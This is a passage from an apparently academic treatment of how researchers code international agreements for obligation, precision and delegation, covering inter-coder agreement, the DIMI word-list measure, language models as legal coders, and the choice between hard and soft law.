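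The method is easy to repeat, but someone has to know the field well enough to write the list. A list made for investment treaties is useless for arms control, and even within its own field it misses new ways of resolving an old ambiguity. Because a clause also earns points just for being present, a definition of "investment" that ends with "and other assets as appropriate" might score as well as one that settles which assets are covered.

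Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, used an even simpler test to code 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by hand. They gave an agreement a 1 if it had specific quantitative targets and a 0 otherwise. The Framework Convention on Climate Change gets a 0, and its Kyoto Protocol, which sets emission targets, gets a 1. They had started with finer scales for some features, but many of the categories contained few or no treaties, and the codings became "much less reliable".

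Even this crude code is related to how many governments ratify an agreement. Bernauer and colleagues found that agreements with targets attracted about 30 percent fewer ratifications than those without, after controlling for the agreement's subject, its provisions on monitoring and assistance, and how long it had been open. Mulesky and colleagues found a similar pattern for demanding human rights obligations, but neither result establishes whether precision itself deters states. A treaty with numerical targets usually also requires more of its members, and Bernauer and colleagues themselves describe such treaties as more demanding.

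A single code for a whole treaty also hides differences between its members and between its articles. The Kyoto Protocol sets emission targets only for the countries in one of its annexes, but it scores 1 even for members without a target. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also scores 1, though many of its 320 articles contain no number.

Numbers are an imperfect sign of precision. A total ban on hunting a species is as precise as a catch quota, so the codebook must specify whether a ban counts as a target of zero. A commitment to "reduce emissions by 20 percent" is ambiguous unless the treaty gives a baseline year. The binary code is more reliable than a finer scale mainly because coders have an easier judgment to make, though that judgment is only partly about precision.

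### Agreement between coders

Abbott and colleagues complain that the legal scholar John King Gamble applied a four-point scale of "concreteness" in 1985 without describing the four points. If another reader gave an article a 2 and Gamble gave it a 3, nobody could tell who had misapplied the scale. Abbott and colleagues describe the five steps of their own scale, but they do not say where "substantial but limited" issues of interpretation end and "broad" discretion begins. Koremenos's project trained its coders on examples, and a usable codebook would similarly need sample provisions from both sides of that line.

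Even with well-defined categories, the raw rate of agreement can be misleading, because two people who use one label most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa is a common correction. Suppose that two coders each read 100 provisions and call every one either precise or vague:

| | Coder B: precise | Coder B: vague | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: precise** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Coder A: vague** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
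| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 provisions, so the observed agreement is 0.90. To work out how much of this luck could produce, imagine that each coder hands out labels at random but still calls 90 percent of provisions precise. Both would say "precise" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would say "vague" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes the expected agreement 0.82. Kappa is the share of the remaining gap that the coders closed:

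κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.44 indicates much weaker agreement than 90 percent suggests. Kappa is this low because at least one coder called 15 provisions in the table vague, but both called only five of them vague. If each coder had called half the provisions vague and they had still agreed on 90, the expected agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

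The correction matters for treaties because some categories are so rare. If two coders each labelled a random 2 percent of agreements vague, they would disagree only about 4 percent of the time. In Koremenos's project, coders disagreed on an average of about 15 questions per agreement, or 4 percent of the quantitative ones, with a range from 2 to 15 percent. This is raw disagreement averaged over hundreds of questions, many as simple as whether the agreement has an annex, so it is weak evidence of how well the coders agreed on precision.

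On a scale with four or five steps, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between "very precise" and "somewhat precise" as seriously as one between "very precise" and "very vague". Weighted kappa suits an ordered scale better because it gives partial credit for near misses. No version of kappa can show that the coders are right, because coders who spent nine months learning a concept from the same teacher should agree with one another but may still disagree with readers who learned it elsewhere.

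### Is the European Union precise?

Better training would not fix some disagreements about precision, such as the one over the European Union. Abbott and colleagues rate its predecessor, the European Community, high on obligation, precision and delegation, but Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A Theory of International Organization*, attribute "studied imprecision" to the EU.

Abbott and colleagues considered much of the Community's law, including the detailed regulations its institutions produce, whereas Hooghe and colleagues asked whether an organisation's founding documents leave its purpose open. They used a list of words to answer yes or no for 76 international organisations in each year from 1950 to 2010. The EU's purpose is deliberately open. Its members aim at "an ever closer union", and Article 352 lets them act on problems the treaties did not foresee if the governments agree unanimously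 and the European Parliament consents.

Both descriptions can be correct. An organisation with an open-ended purpose can use its freedom to write very exact rules, as the EU has done for decades. Hooghe and colleagues found that by 2010, organisations with an open-ended purpose had added an average of 6.2 policy areas since their founding, compared with about one for the rest. This supports their measure as a guide to how organisations grow, but it does not show whether the resulting rules are precise.

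Abbott and colleagues give the Community more than one rating in their table. They rate its original competition articles low on precision, although courts and regulators later developed an extensive body of law from them. The score therefore depends on whether a coder reads only the 1957 treaty, which would lead to a low score, or includes the later case law, which could justify a high one.

The contrast is reversed for NAFTA. Hooghe and colleagues count it among the organisations whose purpose is specified in considerable detail, but one of the vaguest phrases Abbott and colleagues cite comes from its labour side agreement.

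These differences arose because the teams measured different things, so a high kappa within each team would not have revealed them. A codebook for precision should state which documents count, at what date, and whether the coder is rating the organisation's purpose or the conduct it requires. Cases like the EU have also encouraged researchers to replace human readers with a word list, as in the dictionary-based measure of imprecision (DIMI).

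### Precise rules that constrain little

A vague rule can constrain people more than an exact one, as the "drive slowly" sign shows. Suppose drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour take "slowly" to mean anything from 30 to 45. The sign is less precise than a limit of 55, which has only one interpretation. But every speed in the sign's range is slower than they would otherwise drive, while the limit would let them keep going 50. A coder therefore can't tell how much a rule constrains people without knowing how they would behave in its absence.

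The example works only because the drivers interpret "slowly" sincerely. A driver in a hurry could decide that 49 is slow enough, and without a police officer or a court to disagree, the sign would have little effect. Abbott and colleagues therefore expect general wording to weaken most rules, unless the parties have delegated interpretation to someone else.

Drafters can also use exact language to limit what a rule covers. The precisely worded test ban treaty of 1963 left the nuclear powers free to test underground, which they did for decades. Because tax treaties set exact criteria for what counts as a permanent business presence, a company can work out how to stay just short of one. Similarly, a developer could promise in its frontier safety framework to run extra tests on every model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power. The promise would be easy to check, but the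 developer could avoid the tests by using slightly less.

Precision can also limit the enforcer. At the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court, the United States called for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense" because it did not want to give the court broad authority. Exact definitions help soldiers and officials know what is forbidden, but they stop judges from extending the law to conduct that the drafters did not list.

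A coder who rewards exact wording wherever it appears will raise a text's score every time the drafter adds a well-defined exception. It is safer to code the precision of the duty and of its exceptions separately, and to record what each exception removes. The Treaty of Rome's ban on price fixing would then score high on the duty alone, while a framework that made a vague promise of testing but listed exactly which models were exempt would score low on the duty and high on the exceptions.

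## Measuring imprecision with a word list

DIMI replaces the human coder with a search for 54 words. Two political scientists published it in 2023 to give the field a score anyone could reproduce. It costs almost nothing to run, works on any written agreement and gives the same score every time, but it is less certain that the score measures precision.

### The 54 words

To build their list, the developers started with *The Concept of Legalization* and a companion article on hard and soft law, then collected every article that cited either one and had itself been cited at least five times. They searched these 473 articles, and some of the books the articles referred to, for words that scholars treat as signs of imprecision in international agreements. They found seven: "appropriate", "reasonable", "critical", "necessary", "essential", "substantial" and "adequate". Adding synonyms from the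 *Oxford Thesaurus of English* brought the total to 54.

Most words have borderline cases, so a list of every vague word would flag nearly every sentence. The developers included only words they believe negotiators habitually use to leave room for interpretation. They left out "common interest", "opinion" and "good faith", although "good faith" is much of the reason the disarmament duty in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to judge.

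The procedure could not have added modal verbs such as "may" and "should", or a verb like "endeavour", to the list, because all seven core words are adjectives and a thesaurus gives other adjectives as their synonyms.

Weismann (2018), in *How Vague Are International Agreements?*, instead built a measure of treaty vagueness from a survey of international lawyers. Lawyers may know better than political scientists which words cause disputes, but a survey is harder to repeat than a word search.

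### From words to a score

The developers scored only the main body of each treaty. They left out preambles because they contain mostly exhortations. They also left out annexes and protocols because they could not check hundreds of pages of technical detail for conversion errors. Annexes often hold an agreement's most exact provisions, so leaving them out probably makes some treaties look vaguer than they are.

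Software then splits the text into sentences, treating colons and semicolons as sentence endings too, and drops any fragment of four words or fewer. A sentence gets a 1 if it contains at least one listed word and a 0 otherwise. With *N* sentences and codes *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the score is their average:

DIMI = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *N*

An invented treaty of five sentences shows how this works:

| Sentence | Listed words | Code |
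|---|---|---|
| Members shall take appropriate measures within a reasonable time. | 2 | 1 |
| Each member shall publish its tariffs by 1 March. | 0 | 0 |
| The Council shall meet twice a year. | 0 | 0 |
| A member may consult the Secretariat where necessary. | 1 | 1 |
| Members shall endeavour to promote trade. | 0 | 0 |

Two of the five sentences contain a listed word, so the score is 40 percent. The first sentence has two listed words but counts once.

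DIMI counts a sentence with several vague words only once because of a claim in linguistics that a phrase built from a vague word usually becomes vague itself. If "appropriate measures" already makes a sentence vague, "a reasonable time" does not add to the count. The linguists who made the claim say only that this often happens, but DIMI treats every sentence containing a listed word as vague. "The Secretariat shall send the necessary forms by 1 March" gets a 1 because of the word "necessary", although few people would argue about what the sentence requires.

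The way the software splits sentences can also distort the score. Suppose a provision reads, "Members must take the following steps as appropriate: publish their tariffs every year; inspect all imports at the border; report the results to the Council." "As appropriate" weakens all three duties, but the software counts four sentences and flags only the first, for a score of 25 percent. The same text punctuated only with commas would count as one sentence and score 100 percent.

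An alternative is to divide the number of listed words by the total number of words, excluding common ones such as "the". The developers tried this, and the two versions correlated at 0.93 across their sample, so the choice makes little difference to the overall ranking. It did, however, affect one of their main findings.

### Seventy-six founding treaties

The developers applied DIMI to the founding treaties of 76 international organisations, which contain almost 20,000 sentences. On average, 9.3 percent of a treaty's sentences contained a listed word. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had the lowest score, zero, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had the highest, 23.4 percent.

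In practice, DIMI comes close to a search for three of its 54 words. "Necessary", "appropriate" and "reasonable" appear in more than 1,500 of the flagged sentences, while the next seven words together add only about 500. The developers defend "necessary", the most disputed of the three, on the grounds that treaties tend to use it in phrases such as "if deemed necessary", and use "shall" to mean that something is compulsory.

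They then used regression to test whether four features of an organisation go with vaguer wording.

| Feature | Expected effect on imprecision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only one major power among the founders | Higher | Higher by 15 percentage points |
| Delegation of decisions to permanent bodies such as a secretariat | Higher | Higher by 20 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels |
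| Number of founding states | Higher | No significant association |
| Pooling, meaning that states give up vetoes or accept binding decisions | Lower | No significant association |

The first row is based on the idea that a powerful state wants room to interpret the rules in its own favour and can refuse to join without it. The second is based on the assumption that governments keep a mandate imprecise so that the institution can adapt. Both estimates look surprisingly large for a sample whose scores span only 23.4 points.

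The power result survived most robustness checks. It held for organisations founded after 1944, without three outliers (the OSCE, the International Criminal Court and the African Union), and with only the seven core words. It also held when the developers measured power by counting the major powers, but not when they measured how concentrated power was among all the members. Delegation did nearly as well, but fell just short of significance when they scored words instead of sentences (p = 0.107). The number of states became significant when tested on its own. With only 76 treaties, the null results for membership and pooling are weak evidence that these factors don't matter.

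The delegation result agrees with Koremenos's finding, based on human ratings, that less precise agreements more often delegate dispute settlement. But the result may partly reflect drafting habits. Clauses that give authority to a council often let it take "necessary" or "appropriate" measures, so a treaty that delegates more will contain more of the listed words even if its other provisions are exact. The word list's developers claim only correlations.

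### Helsinki and ASEAN

DIMI ranks the Helsinki Final Act, from which the OSCE grew, as the least precise of the 76 texts. Abbott and colleagues list it as high in precision. Their table allows only "high" or "low", and elsewhere they call the Act "moderately precise", which could be rounded either way, but even "moderately precise" is far from last place.

Both readings have some support in the text. Under the Final Act, states should announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, which is as exact as anything in a binding treaty. Its loose provisions include one on how long governments may take to decide visa requests. A human reader may give the exact passages more weight, while DIMI counts every sentence equally.

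DIMI's developers argue that the score fits the history, in which negotiators fought over every word for two and a half years and deliberately created a non-binding conference with plenty of political flexibility. The argument is not very convincing, because long negotiations can also produce exact wording, and non-binding status is a matter of obligation rather than precision. If governments that don't want to be bound also write "as appropriate" more often, DIMI will record some of their reluctance as imprecision.

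ASEAN's founding text, the Bangkok Declaration of 1967, is the harder case for the measure. It contains none of the 54 words, so it counts as perfectly precise. Yet its aims include accelerating economic growth and promoting regional peace and stability, and a human coder would struggle to say what conduct either aim requires.

The developers reply that ASEAN is "fuzzy" in other ways, with a very short declaration, no powerful secretariat and little formal procedure, but that they define imprecision solely as ambiguous language. The five founders agreed on the declaration's text in a few meetings with little controversy, and the developers think it gives nobody a basis for expansive interpretation. They add that imprecision scores are only weakly related to text length across the sample (r = 0.2, p = 0.09).

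That correlation does not address the problem that short texts can score at either extreme by chance. If each sentence had an independent 9.3 percent chance of containing a listed word, a text of 20 sentences would have a 0.907²⁰, or 14 percent, chance of scoring zero. For a treaty of average length in this sample, about 260 sentences, the chance would be almost zero. The reply also narrows the meaning of precision, because a text without the word "appropriate" can still leave readers unsure what it requires.

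### What a word list misses

Leaving a detail out of a text can lower its imprecision score, because the word list counts vague phrases and not omissions. If a treaty requires members to report accidents "within a reasonable time", deleting the deadline removes a flagged phrase, although members then know even less about when to report. The list's developers acknowledge that other scholars count gaps and contradictions as imprecision, but they chose to study only the wording.

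Defining a vague term can raise a text's imprecision score, even though it makes the text more precise. Suppose a treaty of ten sentences uses "reasonable period" once, for a score of 10 percent. The drafters then add "A reasonable period means 30 days". The new sentence also contains "reasonable", so the score rises to 2/11, or 18 percent.

DIMI doesn't count hortatory verbs such as "endeavour" or permissions such as "may". Leaving them out is partly correct, because a hortatory verb weakens obligation, not precision. But "endeavour to promote trade" is also open-ended, and it scores zero, as does "The Council may adopt any measure", which leaves the Council free to do almost anything. DIMI therefore misses discretion that the drafters granted in plain words.

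The score also weights all sentences equally. Article 352, which lets the EU act on problems its treaties did not foresee, refers to "necessary" action and "appropriate" measures, but it adds only as much to the score as a sentence about adequate office space. The developers looked for an effective way to weight sentences by importance and did not find one, though they suggest that researchers could score particular groups of provisions separately.

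Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, objects that the results of dictionary methods depend on which words are listed, and that these methods do not separate vagueness from generality. A vague term has unclear boundaries, while a general term covers a broad category. If a park had banned "horse-drawn carriages" in 1885, the ban would not have covered the first cars a year later, but a ban on "vehicles" would have. Neither ban contains a listed word, so DIMI treats them alike.

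The distinction matters when technology changes. Canfil asked 450 practising lawyers and advanced law students to advise on whether a fictional treaty restricted a new satellite. When the treaty used specific terms, participants readily applied it to a satellite with familiar technology but not to one with a novel orbit, an effect of 4.8 points on a seven-point scale. When the terms were more general, participants tended to say the treaty restricted both satellites, even when their client was a government that wanted permission. The general version also contained some vague wording, so the trial can't separate the effect of generality from that of vagueness. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention lists banned substances by chemical structure, and Russia's novichok nerve agents were not on the list.

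### Language models as coders

A language model could in principle correct many of these errors, because it can read a definition, recognise a permission and follow a cross-reference. Researchers already use models to code laws in bulk, but they do not always check the results against human coding.

*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) compared a phrase list with a language model, Llama 3.3, on 20 Greek laws. The list contained 47 vague phrases and 12 patterns that signal a decision left to ministers. It flagged 214 ambiguities, and the model flagged 312. The two sets overlapped by more than 70 percent on vague terms and ministerial decisions. Most of the model's extra finds were circular references and contradictory clauses, which are very hard to catch with a list. Experts had not yet checked either set, so it is unclear how many of the extra finds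 were false alarms.

*Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) used language models to classify 3,726 passages from privacy policies that three experts had already coded. The models' agreement with the experts' majority vote had a kappa of 0.63, below the average of 0.71 among the experts themselves. Accuracy was 81.3 percent where all three experts had agreed and 57.7 percent where they had not. The lower figure is hard to interpret because an expert had rejected the answer counted as correct on those passages.

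*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar pattern in texts from 14 political science studies, which 13 models and a group of human coders recoded. Recent models agreed with careful humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another. Where the models disagreed strongly among themselves, agreement between experts also fell, from 93 to 60 percent. Disagreement between models may therefore be an inexpensive way to find passages that people will read differently.

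Models can also sort provisions into obligations, permissions and prohibitions, which DIMI does not distinguish. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) used models to translate part of an Australian telecommunications code into formal rules. An experienced person can translate four or five pages a day. They report promising agreement with experts' versions, but some of the errors were serious. One output listed the conditions under which a company may close a customer's complaint but left out the basic rule that it must otherwise keep the complaint open. With an early prompt, a model turned a permission to close a complaint into a duty to close it. The models also gave varying answers to identical requests, even with their randomness settings at the minimum, so this kind of coding lacks some of the reproducibility that DIMI was designed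 to provide.

Human checks can catch such errors, but they take work. For their survey of AI rules, Schwab and colleagues required two researchers to validate any record marked as low-confidence and let outside experts overrule the model. They also wrote fourteen major versions of their codebook. The model saved them work on extraction, but they still had to decide what each code meant.

Asking a model for an overall rating of vagueness is riskier. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues, 2026) scored American local ordinances on four qualities, including how much discretion they leave to officials and how hard they are to understand. For each quality, a small model made 200,000 pairwise comparisons among 10,000 ordinances, and the researchers trained a second, cheaper model to reproduce the resulting ranking. The second model's scores correlated with the ranking at between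 0.82 and 0.94. This shows that one model can reproduce another's judgments, but not that a lawyer would agree with either, and the researchers say they would like lawyers and judges to evaluate the annotations.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) compared model ratings with human judgments, and the ratings did poorly. In the paper's own measure, DELTA, raters are given a rule and a set of concrete cases. They judge whether the rule permits each case and whether it prohibits it, rather than whether the text sounds vague. If *x* is the average judgment that a case is allowed, from 0 to 1, the case's disagreement score is 4*x*(1 − *x*). A unanimous verdict scores 0, an even split scores 1, and a nine-to-one split scores 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. The rule's score is the average over all its cases. DELTA comes closer than DIMI to what Abbott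 and colleagues mean by precision.

Dong and colleagues built their human benchmark by writing 20 versions of a university speech policy and having 30 American adults apply each version to 20 real campus controversies. They then had a language model simulate the raters. The simulated scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human ones, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. A model's direct rating of ambiguity was only weakly related to human disagreement, and a word-based score was hardly related at all. The word-based score averages the words' concreteness, using ratings for about 40,000 English words, so its weak result is only indirect evidence against DIMI.

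A correlation of 0.48 on 20 policies is moderate, and Dong and colleagues do not claim more for it. DELTA scores also depend on the chosen cases and raters. Any rule will look clear if it is tested only on easy cases, so DELTA scores cannot be compared across studies the way two DIMI scores can.

A stricter test of a score is whether it predicts real disputes. Dong and colleagues cite work by Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal, who had a language model grade prediction-market contracts against a rubric for clarity. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the disputed one would get the lower grade about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But Hall and Paschal wrote the rubric by hand for prediction-market contracts, so researchers would need a new one for treaties or company commitments.

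## Coding delegation and combining the three dimensions

If a company promises to act "as appropriate", it may be free to do almost anything, or a judge may decide what was appropriate. A word list scores both cases the same, so a coder also has to record who interprets the wording. This is often specified far from the duty itself, in a chapter on disputes at the end of a treaty or in a separate agreement that sets up a court.

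### Two scales for delegation

An outside body can decide disputes about existing rules, or it can write new rules and help carry them out. Abbott and colleagues use a separate scale for each. The table pairs the seven steps of their dispute settlement scale with examples.

| Step, from most to least delegation | Example |
|---|---|
| Courts with binding decisions, general jurisdiction and direct access for private parties, which can also supplement the rules; domestic courts have jurisdiction too | European Court of Justice |
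| Courts with limited or consensual jurisdiction, access or authority | International Court of Justice, where only states can bring cases |
| Binding arbitration | The tribunal for claims between Iran and the United States |
| Non-binding arbitration | Panels under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
| Conciliation and mediation | Conciliation under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea |
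| Institutionalized bargaining | Regular consultations in a treaty committee |
| Pure political bargaining | Talks between governments with no agreed procedure |

The scale for rule-making and implementation has eight steps. At the top, a central body issues binding regulations and enforces them. One step down, states must consent to the regulations or can opt out. The third step covers binding internal policies and the power to approve enforcement by others. World Bank policies on environmental assessment fit here, because they bind a borrowing government once they are part of its loan agreement. The WTO's panels also fit here. As Shaffer and Pollack (2010) explain in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, they cannot enforce their own rulings, but they can authorise the winning state to withdraw trade concessions of equivalent value.

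The lower steps, in descending order, are coordination standards, such as technical rules for civil aviation; draft conventions with public monitoring; recommendations with confidential monitoring; statements of norms; and a forum for negotiations. If an AI company invites in an outside assessor and allows it to publish, that arrangement would probably belong on the step with public monitoring.

The top step for dispute settlement is hard to use because it combines features that a court may have without the others. The WTO, for instance, issues binding rulings, but private firms cannot bring cases there. Access to the court should probably have its own code. In an article reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007), Keohane, Moravcsik and Slaughter argue that tribunals open to individuals tend to hear more cases than tribunals that states control,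 and that those cases lead more readily to challenges to governments.

One agreement can also need several delegation codes. NAFTA had panels whose decisions national courts could enforce, commissions that oversaw particular subjects, and bargaining between governments around a non-binding panel decision. A coder who gave the whole agreement a single code would have to ignore two of these or average all three.

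The powers a text grants may also differ from those people use. Goldstein and colleagues note that governments neglected the GATT's dispute procedures in the 1970s, though these were still available. At the OSCE, the High Commissioner on National Minorities went beyond a mandate only to prevent conflict and actively promoted respect for legal norms. A coder can record the formal powers first and add a separate code for practice.

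### The eight types

Rating obligation, precision and delegation as high or low gives eight combinations, which Abbott and colleagues list roughly from most to least legalized.

| Type | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | High | High | WTO agreement on intellectual property; European Convention on Human Rights |
| II | High | Low | High | The competition articles of the Treaty of Rome |
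| III | High | High | Low | US–Soviet arms control treaties; Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
| IV | Low | High | High (moderate) | Agenda 21, the action plan from the 1992 Rio conference |
| V | High | Low | Low | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
| VI | Low | Low | High (moderate) | OSCE High Commissioner on National Minorities; World Bank |
| VII | Low | High | Low | Technical standards; Forest Principles; Helsinki Final Act |
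| VIII | Low | Low | Low | Group of 7; balance of power |

Experts in the field made these ratings, and other methods can give different results. DIMI, for example, ranks the Helsinki Final Act as the least precise of 76 texts. An arrangement can also change type. The ozone regime began as type V in 1985 and moved to type III two years later, when governments added the Montreal Protocol's detailed rules to the general duties of the Vienna Convention.

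Abbott and colleagues give obligation the most weight because they consider it an especially important part of legalization. Delegation comes next because they see interpretation by third parties as central to legal institutions. This is why the vague competition articles, which were backed by a court, rank above the precise Montreal Protocol, which had no court. Precision gets the least weight because a court or regulator can supply it later. They suggest that many type II arrangements are virtually as legalized as type I.

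That reasoning works for competition law but not for agreements without a court. Abbott and colleagues themselves call precision an especially significant hallmark of legalization between states, where states often interpret their own duties. Precision therefore matters more in types III and V than its low weight implies.

They also warn readers to use the table "indicatively, not as a strict ordering". The "high" delegation in types IV and VI is actually moderate, since real judicial power almost never accompanies a non-binding text. Type IV is not necessarily more legalized than type V. The Helsinki Final Act, which is precise but non-binding, could reasonably rank above the OSCE High Commissioner, who had a modest administrative role and no precise rules to apply. Adding a middle code to each dimension would remove some of these problems but produce 27 types instead of eight.

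Some lawyers object to grading obligation at all. Shaffer and Pollack cite Jan Klabbers, who argues that law cannot be "more or less binding". Shaffer and Pollack think each side is right about a different stage. A judge has to decide whether an instrument binds or not, while negotiators choosing the words beforehand can make it bind more or less in practice.

### Four cases for separating rules from standards

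To separate rules from standards, coders can code obligation as yes or no and leave delegation for later. Ignoring delegation reduces the eight types to four categories: types I and III become binding rules, II and V binding standards, IV and VII non-binding rules, and VI and VIII non-binding standards. An invented fishing agreement illustrates how these four categories differ.

| | Rule | Standard |
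|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | Treaty: "Each state shall catch no more than 10,000 tonnes a year." | Treaty: "Each state shall avoid excessive catches." |
| **Non-binding** | Declaration: "Each state should catch no more than 10,000 tonnes a year." | Declaration: "Each state should avoid excessive catches." |

Suppose a state catches 12,000 tonnes. Under the binding rule, its neighbours can show a breach and make a legal claim. Under the binding standard, they can also make a legal claim, but they have to argue that 12,000 tonnes is excessive. Under the non-binding rule, they can show that the state exceeded the figure but have no legal claim. Under the non-binding standard, they have no legal claim and cannot clearly show that the state fell short, so they can only complain.

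### Who interprets the standard

Delegation matters most for the binding standard. If the fishing treaty has a court, the judges might rule that 12,000 tonnes is excessive because scientists had advised a limit of 10,000. The next state then knows to follow the scientific advice. After several such cases, lawyers can predict fairly well what the treaty forbids as "excessive", even though its wording has not changed.

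American competition law developed this way, as courts built up increasingly precise precedents about which arrangements the Sherman Act forbids. The competition articles of the Treaty of Rome developed similarly, but European institutions also issued regulations. In both systems, a court may reject a company's convenient reading of the law.

Without a court, each fishing state decides for itself whether its catch is excessive. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer left its parties in a similar position, because it did not attach its general commitments to any institution with independent authority. States also have no central legislature to overturn a self-serving interpretation. Type II and type V texts may therefore be equally vague and have the same legal status, but the court decides what a vague word means in type II, while the party with the duty decides in type V.

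However, courts do not always make a standard precise. Finnemore and Toope (2001), in *Alternatives to “Legalization”*, cite a 1969 judgment in which the International Court of Justice held that states should divide the continental shelf by "equitable delimitation", considering all the circumstances. That is hardly more exact than "fairly", although Finnemore and Toope say it has shaped every later negotiation over the shelf. A coder should therefore not raise a text's precision score just because a court exists. It is better to score the wording, name whoever has the final say, and score any case law separately.

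### Why parties choose softer arrangements

If vague or non-binding texts are hard to enforce, governments need a reason to sign them. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who helped write *The Concept of Legalization*, offered several in a companion article, which Shaffer and Pollack summarise. Hard law makes a promise more credible, because breaking it can bring legal sanctions and does more damage to a state's reputation. It also provides someone to fill gaps in the agreement. States tend to choose it when cooperation is valuable and their partners would be tempted to cheat.

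Hard law is also difficult to negotiate. Governments bargain longer and harder over a text they cannot easily escape, especially when there are many of them or when their legislatures must approve the result. They also give up some autonomy, a loss scholars call a sovereignty cost, which is greatest when an outside body can overrule them on a sensitive subject. A government that doesn't know how an issue will develop may regret a firm commitment that is hard to change.

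These costs help explain which dimension governments soften. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted exact, binding limits on weapons but gave no court authority over them. In the ozone regime, governments first accepted binding but general duties and added detail later. At Helsinki, governments agreed to exact notice periods for military manoeuvres in a non-binding text. Abbott and Snidal note that soft law may be a step towards hard law but is often preferable in its own right, so a coder should not assume that a soft agreement is unfinished.

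The account doesn't fully explain why governments choose one kind of softness over another. Opinio Juris' *Why Isn't There More Soft Law?* (2008), a post on an international law blog, asks why states so often sign vague treaties instead of clear non-binding agreements, at least in some prominent cases. Its example is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. The post's partial answer is that states prefer to show greater commitment by making a promise more formal rather than more precise. This would explain the pattern, but not why states have that preference.

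Guzman (2003) asks why states often leave out treaties, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring, even though these could make their commitments more credible. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, suggest that one reason is that punishing a violation, for example by restricting trade, may hurt both the punishing state and the offender, and nobody receives what the offender loses.

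Suppose that making an agreement binding would cut the chance of a breach from 20 to 15 percent but raise the joint loss caused by each punishment from 10 to 40 units. The expected loss from punishment would then rise from 2 to 6 units per agreement. Hard law would prevent only five breaches per hundred agreements, so it is worthwhile only if each breach does more than 80 units of harm. Guzman and Meyer also argue that states use soft law when they are unsure whether current rules will suit them later, because it lets some of them change what everyone expects without a formal renegotiation.

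Shaffer and Pollack add that states sometimes promote soft law elsewhere to undermine a treaty they dislike, particularly when powerful states disagree. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. A soft text can also become harder through its links with other agreements. International food standards from the Codex Alimentarius Commission are formally recommendations, but a coder who reads only the standards would miss that a WTO agreement presumes national measures conforming to them are lawful.

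### The objection from Finnemore and Toope

Finnemore and Toope call Abbott and colleagues' definition of legalization "unnecessarily narrow". They suggest that "legal bureaucratization" would be a more accurate name, because the scheme concentrates on treaties, courts and other formal institutions. It almost completely leaves out customary law, which grows from what states do and accept as legally required. Custom often has no agreed text for a coder to score, yet it is part of the law on self-defence, for example, alongside the UN Charter.

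Finnemore and Toope also question whether law needs precision or delegation to be effective. One imprecise norm that they say has a strong record of influence is states' duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm another state. Many environmental agreements work through shared information and voluntary compliance, with little delegation.

Finnemore and Toope's most serious complaint is that Abbott and colleagues give a circular account of obligation. The account describes a legal obligation by what follows from it, such as legal procedures and a particular way of arguing, but doesn't explain why anyone feels bound. Finnemore and Toope's own explanation is legitimacy. People are more likely to feel bound by rules that are public, clear, fairly stable, possible to obey and not retroactive, and that officials follow themselves. They are also more likely to feel bound by rules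 they helped make.

*Response to Finnemore and Toope* (2001), by the editors of the journal issue in which the scheme appeared, argued that criticising others' concepts is much easier than developing and applying new ones, and that Finnemore and Toope had not produced an alternative that was both broader and coherent. The editors considered their own argument dynamic and attentive to process, and they asked for a research programme that would test the critics' empirical claims fairly.

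For coding, the editors' argument is stronger, because a coder can find a dispute clause in a treaty but usually can't tell from the text how far governments consider the treaty legitimate. A researcher could still code a few of the conditions for legitimacy, by checking whether a rule is public and whether it is retroactive, and by counting how often its drafters change it. Even so, the lack of an alternative scheme doesn't show that obligation, precision and delegation are the right three features, or that they explain why states keep their promises.

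Finnemore and Toope also argue that the three dimensions may work against one another. Detailed rules can frighten away possible members or mobilise domestic opponents, so extra precision may leave a government less willing to be bound. Adding the scores together would hide this conflict.

### How demanding the content is

The concept of legalization excludes content and compliance by design, so researchers have to measure both separately. A duty's demandingness, or stringency, is the gap between what it requires and what the party would have done anyway. Demandingness is easy to confuse with precision because an exact target looks demanding.

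A country might emit 100 million tonnes of a pollutant a year and expect to emit 90 million by 2035 without any treaty. One treaty sets a binding limit of 95 million tonnes for that year, and another sets a binding limit of 60 million. Both would get the same codes for obligation and precision, and they could use the same court. The country would meet the first limit by carrying on as planned, but would have to cut a further 30 million tonnes to meet the second. If it cut its emissions to 70 million in response to the second treaty, it would break that treaty but emit 20 million tonnes less than it would have otherwise.

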